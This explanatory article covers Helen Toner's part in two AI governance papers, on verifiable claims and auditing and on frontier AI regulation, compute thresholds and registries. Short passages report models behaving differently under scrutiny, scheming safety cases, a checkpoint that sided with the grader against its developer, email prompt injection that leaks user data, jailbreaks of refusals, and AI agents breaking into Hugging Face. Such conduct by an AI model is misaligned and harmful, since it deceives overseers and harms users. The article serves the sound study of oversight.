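# Helen Toner on verifiable claims and frontier AI regulation

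## Toner's part in the two papers

Helen Toner is the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University that studies the security implications of artificial intelligence and other new technologies. From 2021 to 2023 she also sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2020 she and many coauthors published a long paper on how AI developers can back up their claims with evidence that outsiders can check. She gave feedback on a second long paper, from July 2023, which makes the case for government regulation of the most capable AI models, but she did not coauthor it. Her own proposal for regulating such models is an October 2023 article she wrote with Timothy Fist, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Fist also coauthored the July paper, so the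 two texts are easy to confuse.

### Career

Toner studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne and later earned a master's in security studies at Georgetown. According to CSET's staff page *Helen Toner*, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. She has worked at CSET since it opened in 2019. In 80,000 Hours' *Helen Toner on security and emerging technology*, the interviewer said she had recently helped found it.

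For most of that time she directed CSET's strategy, and later also its grants for technical research. She became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She still held that title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, and CSET has since dropped "interim" from it.

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment to its board on 8 September 2021. Her seat, on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit body, was unpaid. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations, lists her term as ending on 29 November 2023. She joined the board about seventeen months after the 2020 report came out and was on it when the 2023 paper and her article with Fist appeared.

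### What the papers asked, and the terms they use

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how an AI developer can show outsiders that it behaves as it promises. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had few ways to find out whether a company kept to them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and technology and would not board a plane based only on the manufacturer's publicity. The five lead authors worked at OpenAI, two research centres in Cambridge, and Mila and McGill University in Montreal. Their coauthors came from other universities, Google, Intel and several think tanks, including CSET.

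The central term of the 2020 report is "verifiable claim", which means a statement about an AI system or its development that outsiders can test against evidence. For example, a company might claim that its translation service keeps confidential documents private. A customer who cannot check this has to take the company's word for it. The report recommends ten mechanisms to make such checks possible. The first is the third-party audit, in which an independent body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims or practices. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing others from misusing their systems. An auditor can examine secret material under secure conditions and report whether the claim holds up without making the material public.

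Three years later, on 6 July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) released *Frontier AI Regulation*, which addressed what governments should do about models that might threaten public safety. Its lead authors included staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Brookings Institution, and the others came from universities, think tanks, Microsoft, the AI company Cohere's research arm and a law firm. They concluded that industry self-regulation would probably not be enough.

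The 2023 paper is about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They say "could" because several of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do.

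A regulator therefore needs a way to identify such models early. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. In their October 2023 article, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist explain that training compute is attractive because, for a given type of model, more of it goes with greater capability, and because it is fairly easy to define and measure. A rule can then apply to models trained with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold.

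Registration and licensing come up often in this debate. Registration obliges a developer to enter a model in a government registry and report set facts about it, such as its training compute and test results. Toner and Fist compare it to a corporation registering with each US state where it wants to do business. Licensing obliges a developer to get the government's permission before it develops or deploys a model. A developer that only has to register can carry on after filing its report, whereas one that needs a licence has to wait for a decision and may be refused. Registration mainly gives a government what Anderljung and colleagues call regulatory visibility, which means knowing which advanced models companies are building, what the models can do and how the companies manage the risks.

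### Toner as an author of the 2020 report

The title page of the 2020 report lists 59 authors. (The announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, counts 58 experts, but the author list on the same page has 59 names.) The first five, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger, are marked as equal contributors and corresponding authors. The other 54 follow "roughly in order of contribution". Toner is ninth overall, fourth among those 54, and the first of four from CSET.

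According to a note on the same page, each listed author contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which could mean writing, research or review for one or more sections. Some authors also contributed through a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Except for the five corresponding authors, the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every part of the report.

Toner attended the workshop. An appendix lists 35 attendees, only 14 of whom are also authors, so attendance did not by itself make anyone an author. According to the same appendix, specialists drafted the subsections on the mechanisms they knew, the corresponding authors led the editing, and the text changed a good deal in response to comments. Brundage and colleagues admit that, with so many people involved, it was hard to make sure all of them fully supported all of the content at every stage.

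Toner therefore did real work on the report and, judging by the rough ordering of authors, did more than most of her coauthors. Neither she nor the corresponding authors appear to have said publicly which sections she wrote, researched or reviewed. Given her training in security studies, she might have worked on the appendix on arms control, but that is a guess.

A reader can therefore attribute the ten recommendations to a report that Toner coauthored, but calling any one of them her personal position requires separate evidence, which exists for some of them. When OpenAI announced her appointment in 2021, it mentioned a recent CSET paper in which she and at least one coauthor argued for sharing information about AI accidents. The 2020 report makes a similar recommendation, that developers share more about incidents. In 2023, Toner and Fist again argued for incident sharing, and also for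 supporting a growing profession of third-party auditors. The report's recommendations on audits and incident sharing are thus consistent with what she has argued with far fewer coauthors. No comparable evidence supports attributing other recommendations to her personally, such as the one about security features in AI chips.

### Toner in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper

Toner is not one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors. Her name is in the acknowledgements, where Anderljung and colleagues thank 34 people for "feedback and input on the ideas in this paper".

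Anderljung and colleagues counted detailed feedback, and participation in a workshop on a draft, among the contributions that could make someone an author, so the two lists did not simply separate writers from commenters. A person in the acknowledgements may have contributed less than that, or may have preferred not to be an author. The paper gives no reasons for individual cases, and does not record what any of the 34 advised or whether the authors took the advice. Toner does not appear to have published her comments.

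Thanks of this sort are weak evidence of agreement in any field. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, is in the same list of 34, yet he published a long attack on the paper's approach on 10 July, four days after the paper came out. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. The essay grew out of a review he had agreed to do as a hostile reader. Two of the paper's lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, sent him versions before publication, and a third author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. Howard thanked all three. Toner's line in the acknowledgements doesn't show that she accepted the paper, just as Howard's thanks to Shavit don't show that Shavit rejected it.

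Howard's example does not show that Toner disagreed either. The evidence for her view is in her own writing. In October 2023 she and Fist discussed the paper as other people's work, citing it as "Anderljung et al. 2023". They called the existing proposals valuable contributions, but they preferred a different definition of frontier AI and thought that licences to train such models would be difficult to put into practice at that point. Fist is an author of both texts, but the 2023 paper also has an endorsement note, which is looser than the one from 2020. It does not commit any author, including the lead authors, to all of the paper's claims, so Fist could depart from the paper three months later without contradicting himself.

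The two papers share contributors, which may have added to the confusion in the record. Seven people are authors on both, including Brundage, the first author in 2020, and Anderljung, the last author in 2020 and the first in 2023. Another six, including Toner, were authors in 2020 but appear in the acknowledgements in 2023.

### The OpenAI connection

Four of the 2023 paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation: Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Shavit worked on it as a contractor for the company. Leung and O'Keefe were two of the three people the paper credits with writing, research and setting its direction. OpenAI staff therefore helped write a proposal for regulating companies like OpenAI, and a member of OpenAI's board commented on it. The acknowledgements list names without affiliations, so a reader would not learn of the commenter's board seat from them.

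That connection is relevant, but it shows little about anyone's opinions. According to a note in the paper, an author's participation should not be read as endorsement by their employer. There is no sign that Toner commented on the board's behalf or that the board had any part in the paper.

She and Fist were more open about it in their article. The biographical note at the end states that Toner "serves in an uncompensated capacity on the non-profit board of directors for OpenAI". They also disclosed that Microsoft and OpenAI staff had been technical contributors to the workshops behind the article, which CSET and CNAS had held that summer. A sceptic could still object that a board member of a leading AI company was advising on rules for such companies. But Toner and Fist had disclosed the facts behind that objection, and they warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator.

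### Toner's texts and testimony, by date

- **April 2020:** *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with 58 coauthors. The first version is dated 15 April and the second 20 April.
- **October 2023:** *Regulating the AI Frontier*, with Timothy Fist.
- **2024:** a talk at the TED2024 conference on making AI policy under uncertainty.
- **May 2025:** testimony to a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee on security and transparency around American frontier AI.
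- **22 April 2026:** testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- **Summer 2026:** an op-ed in *Fortune* on an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the gap in AI policy that it exposed.

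## Verifiable claims and the mechanisms that support them

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements" for which "evidence and arguments can be brought to bear on the likelihood" that they are true. A falsifiable statement is precise enough for evidence to count against it. In computer science, formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property. The 2020 report uses "verify" more loosely, to mean giving an outsider good grounds for thinking a claim likely or unlikely.

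An appendix lists sample claims, some of which are much easier to check than others. An auditor can check a developer's claim that it will follow specified data-usage protocols by comparing those protocols with the logs. A promise to act in line with society's interests is an ethical principle, and no particular record would show that the developer had broken it. Publishing a principle is still useful because the company accepts a standard for judging its behaviour, but someone has to break the principle down into narrower claims before anyone can test it.

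For this, Brundage and colleagues borrow the assurance case from safety engineering. An assurance case starts from a broad claim, such as "this nuclear power plant is safe", and divides it into subclaims. Evidence from testing, design work or past operation supports each subclaim, along with explicit arguments for why that evidence is enough. In some industries a regulator grants a safety certificate only if it accepts the case.

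A precise disclosure can still be impossible for outsiders to verify. If a company publishes how much computing power it used to develop a model but shows nobody its records, the figure could be false without any outsider knowing.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET brief that Toner coauthored, is about costly signals, another way to make promises believable. CSET describes these as pledges whose makers will suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. That potential loss makes the pledge believable, whereas a verifiable claim relies on evidence. For example, if a company legally bound itself to share the benefits of AI widely, a step the 2020 report discusses, its commitment would be credible before there was any conduct to inspect. A company can also combine the two approaches by letting auditors publish their findings, which supplies evidence and makes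 a later retreat embarrassing.

### Auditing and the other institutional mechanisms

The 2020 report sorts its ten mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware. It begins with third-party auditing, since developers keep much of the evidence private. An auditor could check a developer's own claims or compare its work with an independent standard. Audits could cover subjects such as privacy protection, the testing a system went through, and the sources of its data and labour.

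Brundage and colleagues leave open who should do third-party auditing. They mention an independent body with government-backed power to impose penalties, several agencies working within government, and private expert organisations. They also mention internal auditors who publish some of their results, although that is not strictly third-party auditing. Another idea is a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcome it wants and private bodies compete to design and run the oversight. They see private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

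In 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI systems, and nobody had settled who would pay. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend only that a coalition of interested parties create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. The main limit is that an audit's quality depends on the auditor's incentives. In financial accounting, firms prefer auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to be honest. Licensing auditors might also help, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that one licence could cover a field as varied as AI.

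Red teaming deals with risks that developers fail to anticipate. A red team acts as an attacker and looks for flaws in a system or an organisation. The report recommends that developers run such exercises and share their tools and best practices. Sharing is difficult when the details are commercial secrets, and if every company used the same methods, they could all miss the same flaws.

Outsiders also find problems, but they have little incentive to look and often no formal way to report what they find. Software companies already pay "bug bounties" to people who report security holes, and the report recommends that AI developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems. Bounties are less effective for flaws that take a lot of work to uncover. Researchers needed substantial analysis, for instance, to find racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. There may also be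 too few bounty hunters for a lack of reports to be strong evidence that a system is free of these problems.

The last institutional mechanism is sharing information about AI incidents, cases where a system behaves unexpectedly and causes or could have caused harm. A company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment alone while others learn from it, so companies mostly publicise their successes. The report recommends that developers share more, including through joint channels, and suggests that a neutral third party could collect and anonymise incident reports. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether a company had reported everything.

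### Software mechanisms

Commercial aircraft carry flight recorders, but AI systems often lack comparable logs of how people designed, tested and ran them. Without such an audit trail, investigators may be unable to trace the steps that led to an accident. The report recommends that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses. They would have to decide what to log, balancing completeness and tamper resistance against efficiency.

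Logs of what a system did may not show why it did it. Interpretability researchers try to explain how models work internally, and the report recommends that developers and funders support this work with a focus on risk assessment and auditing. An explanation can sound clear but misdescribe the model, and researchers find this hard to rule out because they usually have no independent account of the model's workings to compare it with.

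Privacy-preserving machine learning lets people train or use a model without exposing all the data or the model. One technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to hide individuals. Brundage and colleagues illustrate it with a survey in which each person flips a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and answers yes or no according to a second flip if it lands tails. A single "yes" doesn't reveal much about the person who gave it, but the noise largely cancels out in a big sample. If a share *p* of people would honestly say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, so 40% yes answers imply that *p* is about 30%.

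Other techniques keep raw data on people's own devices or compute on encrypted data. In 2020 few developers had the skills to use them, and there were no common standards for comparing them. The report recommends shared tools with common performance measures. Each technique protects against only some threats, and may slow computation or make the model less accurate.

### Hardware mechanisms

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program and its data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. In 2020 enclaves were available on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips that developers increasingly used for AI. The report recommends that industry and academia develop security features for those chips, or at least agree on best practices for using secure hardware. The slowdown from using an enclave can be small. In one test that the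 report cites, a pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside. But an enclave's guarantees depend on assumptions about the chip and its software, and researchers have sometimes broken them.

Academics could check more of industry's claims if they had enough computing power to rerun the work or test large models themselves. The report therefore asks governments to fund much more computing power for academics. This would be expensive, and the report acknowledges that the money could be spent on other things.

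The remaining mechanism, high-precision compute measurement, would make claims about training compute easier to check. An inspector can count chips, and each chip can perform only a known number of operations a second, but anyone with access to code, data or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues call hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle".

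In practice there was no standard way to count operations. Chips do arithmetic at different levels of numerical precision, so a single total can combine 8-bit and 64-bit operations, which place different demands on the hardware. A developer might also start from an existing model and count only the additional training.

Even with those questions settled, a count of chips may not be enough. Take an invented example. A developer says that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations. It used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The most they could have done is

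20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 operations.

Real runs fall short of this maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of the maximum that goes into training is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit, but at 65% it would have used about 1.01 × 10^26, just over it. The claim is true only if average utilisation stayed below about 64%, and an outsider cannot tell whether it did from the number of chips and the dates. Checking the claim requires usage records showing how many chips worked on the run, for how long and at what rate.

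A smaller cluster would make this easier. Even at perfect utilisation, 12,000 of the same chips could perform only about 9.3 × 10^25 operations over the same 90 days. An auditor who could confirm the chip count and the dates would not need utilisation records, provided no other machines had contributed.

Records could also reveal work that a company had left out. If the logs in the example covered only 60 of the 90 days, an auditor could ask what the chips did for the other 30. The 2020 report makes the general point that an auditor might notice that more computing power was available than a project reportedly used.

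The report recommends that one or more AI labs account for the compute used in a single project in great detail, then report on whether others could adopt the method. It does not support requiring this of everyone, because the work costs money and might be feasible only for simple projects, and because companies and government labs may have reasons to keep the results confidential. It is more optimistic about large cloud data centres, where a few operators could introduce good practices covering much of AI development.

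### Auditing in 2026

Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 paper, now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's role is mainly to make audits possible and pilot a few, not to become the industry's auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, sets out what such audits should involve. Toner is not one of its 48 authors.

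They want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims and also to evaluate their practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit should cover the whole organisation, including information security, how the company makes safety decisions, and internal deployment, which is the company's own use of its models. Testing released products is not enough, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public.

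Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI, is roughly the best that current practice offers. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Here auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

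AVERI's work with Google DeepMind shows one way to provide deeper access. It was a test of one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, not an audit of the company. Usually, either outside testers send their questions to the company, which could train a model on them and inflate later scores, or the company hands over the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and risks losing valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a method that avoids both risks.

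The model answers the questions inside a secure enclave. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* explains that the two sides first approve the code the enclave will run. The encrypted weights and questions go in only after the hardware produces cryptographic evidence that it is running that code. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then sent Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

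The pilot thus combined outside testing with two other mechanisms from the 2020 report, secure hardware and privacy-preserving software. It also has personal links to that report. Andrew Trask of OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software, was a coauthor, and William Isaac of Google DeepMind attended the 2019 workshop. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks CSET for early funding and names Toner among the many people who helped steer the software's development, but does not explain what she did.

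The method still required some trust in Google. According to MINT Research, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the evidence about what the enclave was running. The method added less than 5% in computing overhead, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Nobody published a safety score, so the pilot is evidence that the method works but provides little evidence about whether Gemini is safe.

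### Audits in law

The Google DeepMind pilot was voluntary, but Illinois will require audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent audits of their compliance from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. AVERI endorsed the bill.

Congress has moved more slowly. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They published it for comment before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of leading developers twice a year and suspend state laws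 on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, the suspension could affect state audit laws like the one in Illinois.

Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it drew on the larger draft. The Act includes independent audits and incident reporting, and developers' duties depend on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

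### Objections to relying on verifiable claims

A company could make claims that are true and well supported but irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, even though people usually care more about the broad ones. For example, it is easier to show that a model scores well on a safety test than that it is safe. An assurance case helps because the company has to explain how the narrow result supports the broad claim, so critics can challenge that reasoning.

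In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while misleading the people in charge. They found substantial new concerns that affected the scope of the company's case. So outside review can expose a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, but only if reviewers are allowed to question the choice of claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should be able to set their own criteria.

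Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. A firm that wants repeat business has a reason to go easy on its client, and so does an evaluator that needs access, even if it takes no money. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of several companies' models. To fund audits on a large scale, Brundage has suggested pooling industry money, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditor. These safeguards are sensible, but most are still proposals, and developers covered by the Illinois law will commission their own audits.

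The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. An appendix to the 2020 report notes that a model will not necessarily act in the field as it did in testing. This weakens claims about what a model will do after release, but not claims such as how much compute a company used, which usage records can settle. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, with audit findings that lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. That would catch some changes after release, but not a model that behaves well whenever it expects scrutiny.

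Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wants outside assessors to examine the training process as well as the finished model. It worries that a bad tendency could appear partway through training and then become hidden. In an experiment described by MINT Research, Apollo compared copies of a model saved at different points in an OpenAI training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late copy sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier copy. This shows that such a tendency can change a great deal during training, but not that it can become hidden.

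Outsiders have had little chance to check AI companies' claims. In summer 2026, three researchers acting on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how AI agents had come to break into Hugging Face. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training.

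## Frontier AI regulation: the 2023 paper and Toner and Fist's alternative

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for binding rules on frontier models. They reasoned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that it is hard to keep deployed models from causing harm, and that models spread quickly.

### Why rules for particular uses are not enough

A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. A developer cannot test a general-purpose model for everything it might be able to do, and the model's abilities can grow after release. Users discovered, for instance, that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step.

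In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps mostly reflect how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test accepts only a fully correct ten-digit answer, and errors in different digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right half the time will pass about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will pass about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The underlying skill may have improved steadily even though the test score jumped. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict them. That reply is good enough for a regulator, who would still be surprised by a jump that experts can explain only afterwards.

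The second premise is that safeguards can fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. Developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the same persuasive writing could serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

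Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was far cheaper. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than build one, if they got a copy. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, people had posted them on public websites. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, in November 2020. About two years later, another group released OpenFold, a similarly capable model that anyone could download.

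Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical. Whoever leaked LLaMA only had to copy files, whereas the OpenFold team had to reproduce AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 is also a narrow model, which their definition of frontier AI excludes, so its reproduction is evidence about how fast AI advances spread in general rather than frontier AI in particular.

If the premises hold, rules for particular sectors will leave gaps. A rule about AI in hospitals binds hospitals, which a regulator can easily find, but it does little to stop a criminal with a stolen model or to prevent harm before release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want regulation to start during development and continue after deployment.

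### Standards, visibility and compliance

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives. The second is giving regulators visibility into frontier AI development through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply, which could range from voluntary certification to an authority that can fine them or, at the strictest, a licensing system.

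Since standards for frontier AI barely existed in 2023, they suggest four as a minimum:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers should test for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer or user intends.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Independent experts should examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
- **Deployment rules tied to risk.** The results should determine whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards.
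- **Monitoring after release.** Developers should reassess the model when new information appears, perhaps with a lighter check every three months.

The deployment rules are the most concrete of these. A chatbot that can answer elementary school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that can help design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity might be released with identity checks on users and close monitoring. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it. A capability counts as dangerous only if it lets people do significantly more harm than they could without the model.

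Anderljung and colleagues think licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They write that licences for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks. Their critics sometimes suggest they are less cautious about licensing than this.

If those conditions were met, a licence to deploy would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. They also consider a licence to develop, since thieves could steal a model before its release and a company might use a powerful model internally without selling it. Such a licence might require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. The precedents they cite are American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

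### What Toner and Fist would do first

Toner and Fist also wanted government involvement, but in October 2023 they sorted the possible rules by how soon a government could use them. They considered registration and reporting "shovel-ready". Under their plan, nobody could legally use, buy or sell a frontier model unless its developer had registered it, which would give legitimate developers a reason to take part. The registry could collect:

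- the amount of training compute;
- key facts about the training data and the model's design, such as its number of parameters;
- performance on benchmarks and in tests for dangerous capabilities;
- the developer's risk-management and security practices.

The regulator would decide how much of this to publish, since full disclosure could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Toner and Fist also hoped that running a registry would build expertise inside government, which could then write stricter rules if necessary.

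Toner and Fist ranked security rules against model theft next, because existing standards for other software would transfer well. They considered mandatory evaluations premature because experts had not agreed on a set of tests. They suggested that developers first report the tests they already ran, so that regulators could gradually turn the good ones into requirements. Licences to train models were among the ideas they thought difficult to implement at the time, because risk management was immature, agencies were short of AI expertise and developers might be driven to evade the rules. The measures they named as promising for later included evaluations and audits but not licensing.

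The two texts are closer on timing than this suggests. Anderljung and colleagues also said governments could consider increasing visibility straight away, and they would have delayed licensing until the risks justified it. They differed from Toner and Fist in making a positive case for licensing as a later step and in defining frontier AI by its possible danger.

### Two definitions and three cases

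Toner and Fist prefer to regulate models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a category that moves as the field advances. The appeal of this approach is that the rules apply without anyone first having to show that a model is dangerous. They distinguish a "thin" frontier, containing only models of unprecedented scale or ability, from a "thicker" one that includes some models slightly behind. Some of the 2023 paper's authors preferred this kind of definition, but the paper does not name them.

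The newest general-purpose model falls under both definitions, but for different reasons. The moving definition covers it because it is the newest. Under the risk-based one, a regulator needs good reason to think it could be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to assume this of the next generation of models, so for this model the two definitions differ little in practice unless a developer contests the assumption.

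A dangerous general-purpose model that is two years behind the frontier would fall under the risk-based definition but not under a thin moving frontier. A thicker frontier might include it, depending on where the regulator draws the edge. If the model was at the frontier when it was new, the government would at least have its registration on file. But if a smaller company has just trained it using cheaper methods, the government may not know about it. This is the most serious weakness of the moving definition, since a model does not become safe because a better one exists. The model could become less of a concern if society's defences improved, but then the risk-based definition might stop covering it too.

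The third case is a dangerous narrow biology model, such as one a laboratory built only to make pathogens more virulent. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such models from their definition of frontier AI, but include general models that someone could adapt to the same purpose. They argue that targeted laws suit narrow models better, partly because the developer's intent is easier to show. Toner and Fist leave narrow models as an open question. Neither definition clearly covers the laboratory's model, so a government would need a separate rule for it.

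Toner and Fist's definition suits their registry because the registry exists to reduce uncertainty about what new models can do. It would be a poor basis for rules meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. The risk-based definition is better for that purpose, though it is hard to apply.

### Compute thresholds since 2023

Either definition needs a practical test that a developer can apply before training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and estimated that this much computing would cost around $100 million or more. A threshold is simple, and a developer who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply with the rules.

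Toner and Fist thought that compute could be part of a definition but would probably not be enough on its own. New methods might need less of it, and strict rules would tempt developers to manipulate how they counted it. They compared this with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large sums into smaller ones. They suggested combining compute with other criteria, such as benchmark results, development cost or number of users, and letting the regulator update the list regularly.

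The federal government adopted a threshold soon afterwards. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety test results. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, so the order covered some of the narrow models that both definitions had left out. It did not require developers to get a licence, which made it close to what Toner and Fist had called ready.

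President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This shows the risk of basing a reporting system on an executive order, which the next president can cancel, but it is little evidence of whether reporting works. States have since passed their own laws. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's law aims to produce evidence about risks that can inform later policy. Toner and Fist recommended much the same sequence.

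Better evidence about thresholds came in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification that this count includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, Anthropic's statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, and a rule fixed at 10^26 operations would not have applied to them.

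This supports one of Toner and Fist's two concerns, that new methods would use less compute. It is not evidence for the other, that developers would keep models small to avoid a legal duty. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to train models more cheaply, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that it was trying to avoid such a duty.

Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen that better algorithms would erode a fixed line, and suggested lowering it by a formula. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. To capture the same level of capability after three years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to

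10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

If the price per operation stayed the same, a training run of that size would cost about $3.7 million instead of $100 million. The rule would still cover models of the same ability, but it would also apply to companies that could not easily afford to comply. A threshold meant to track the moving frontier would instead have to rise whenever the leading developers' training runs grew, so the choice of definition can determine whether the threshold should rise or fall.

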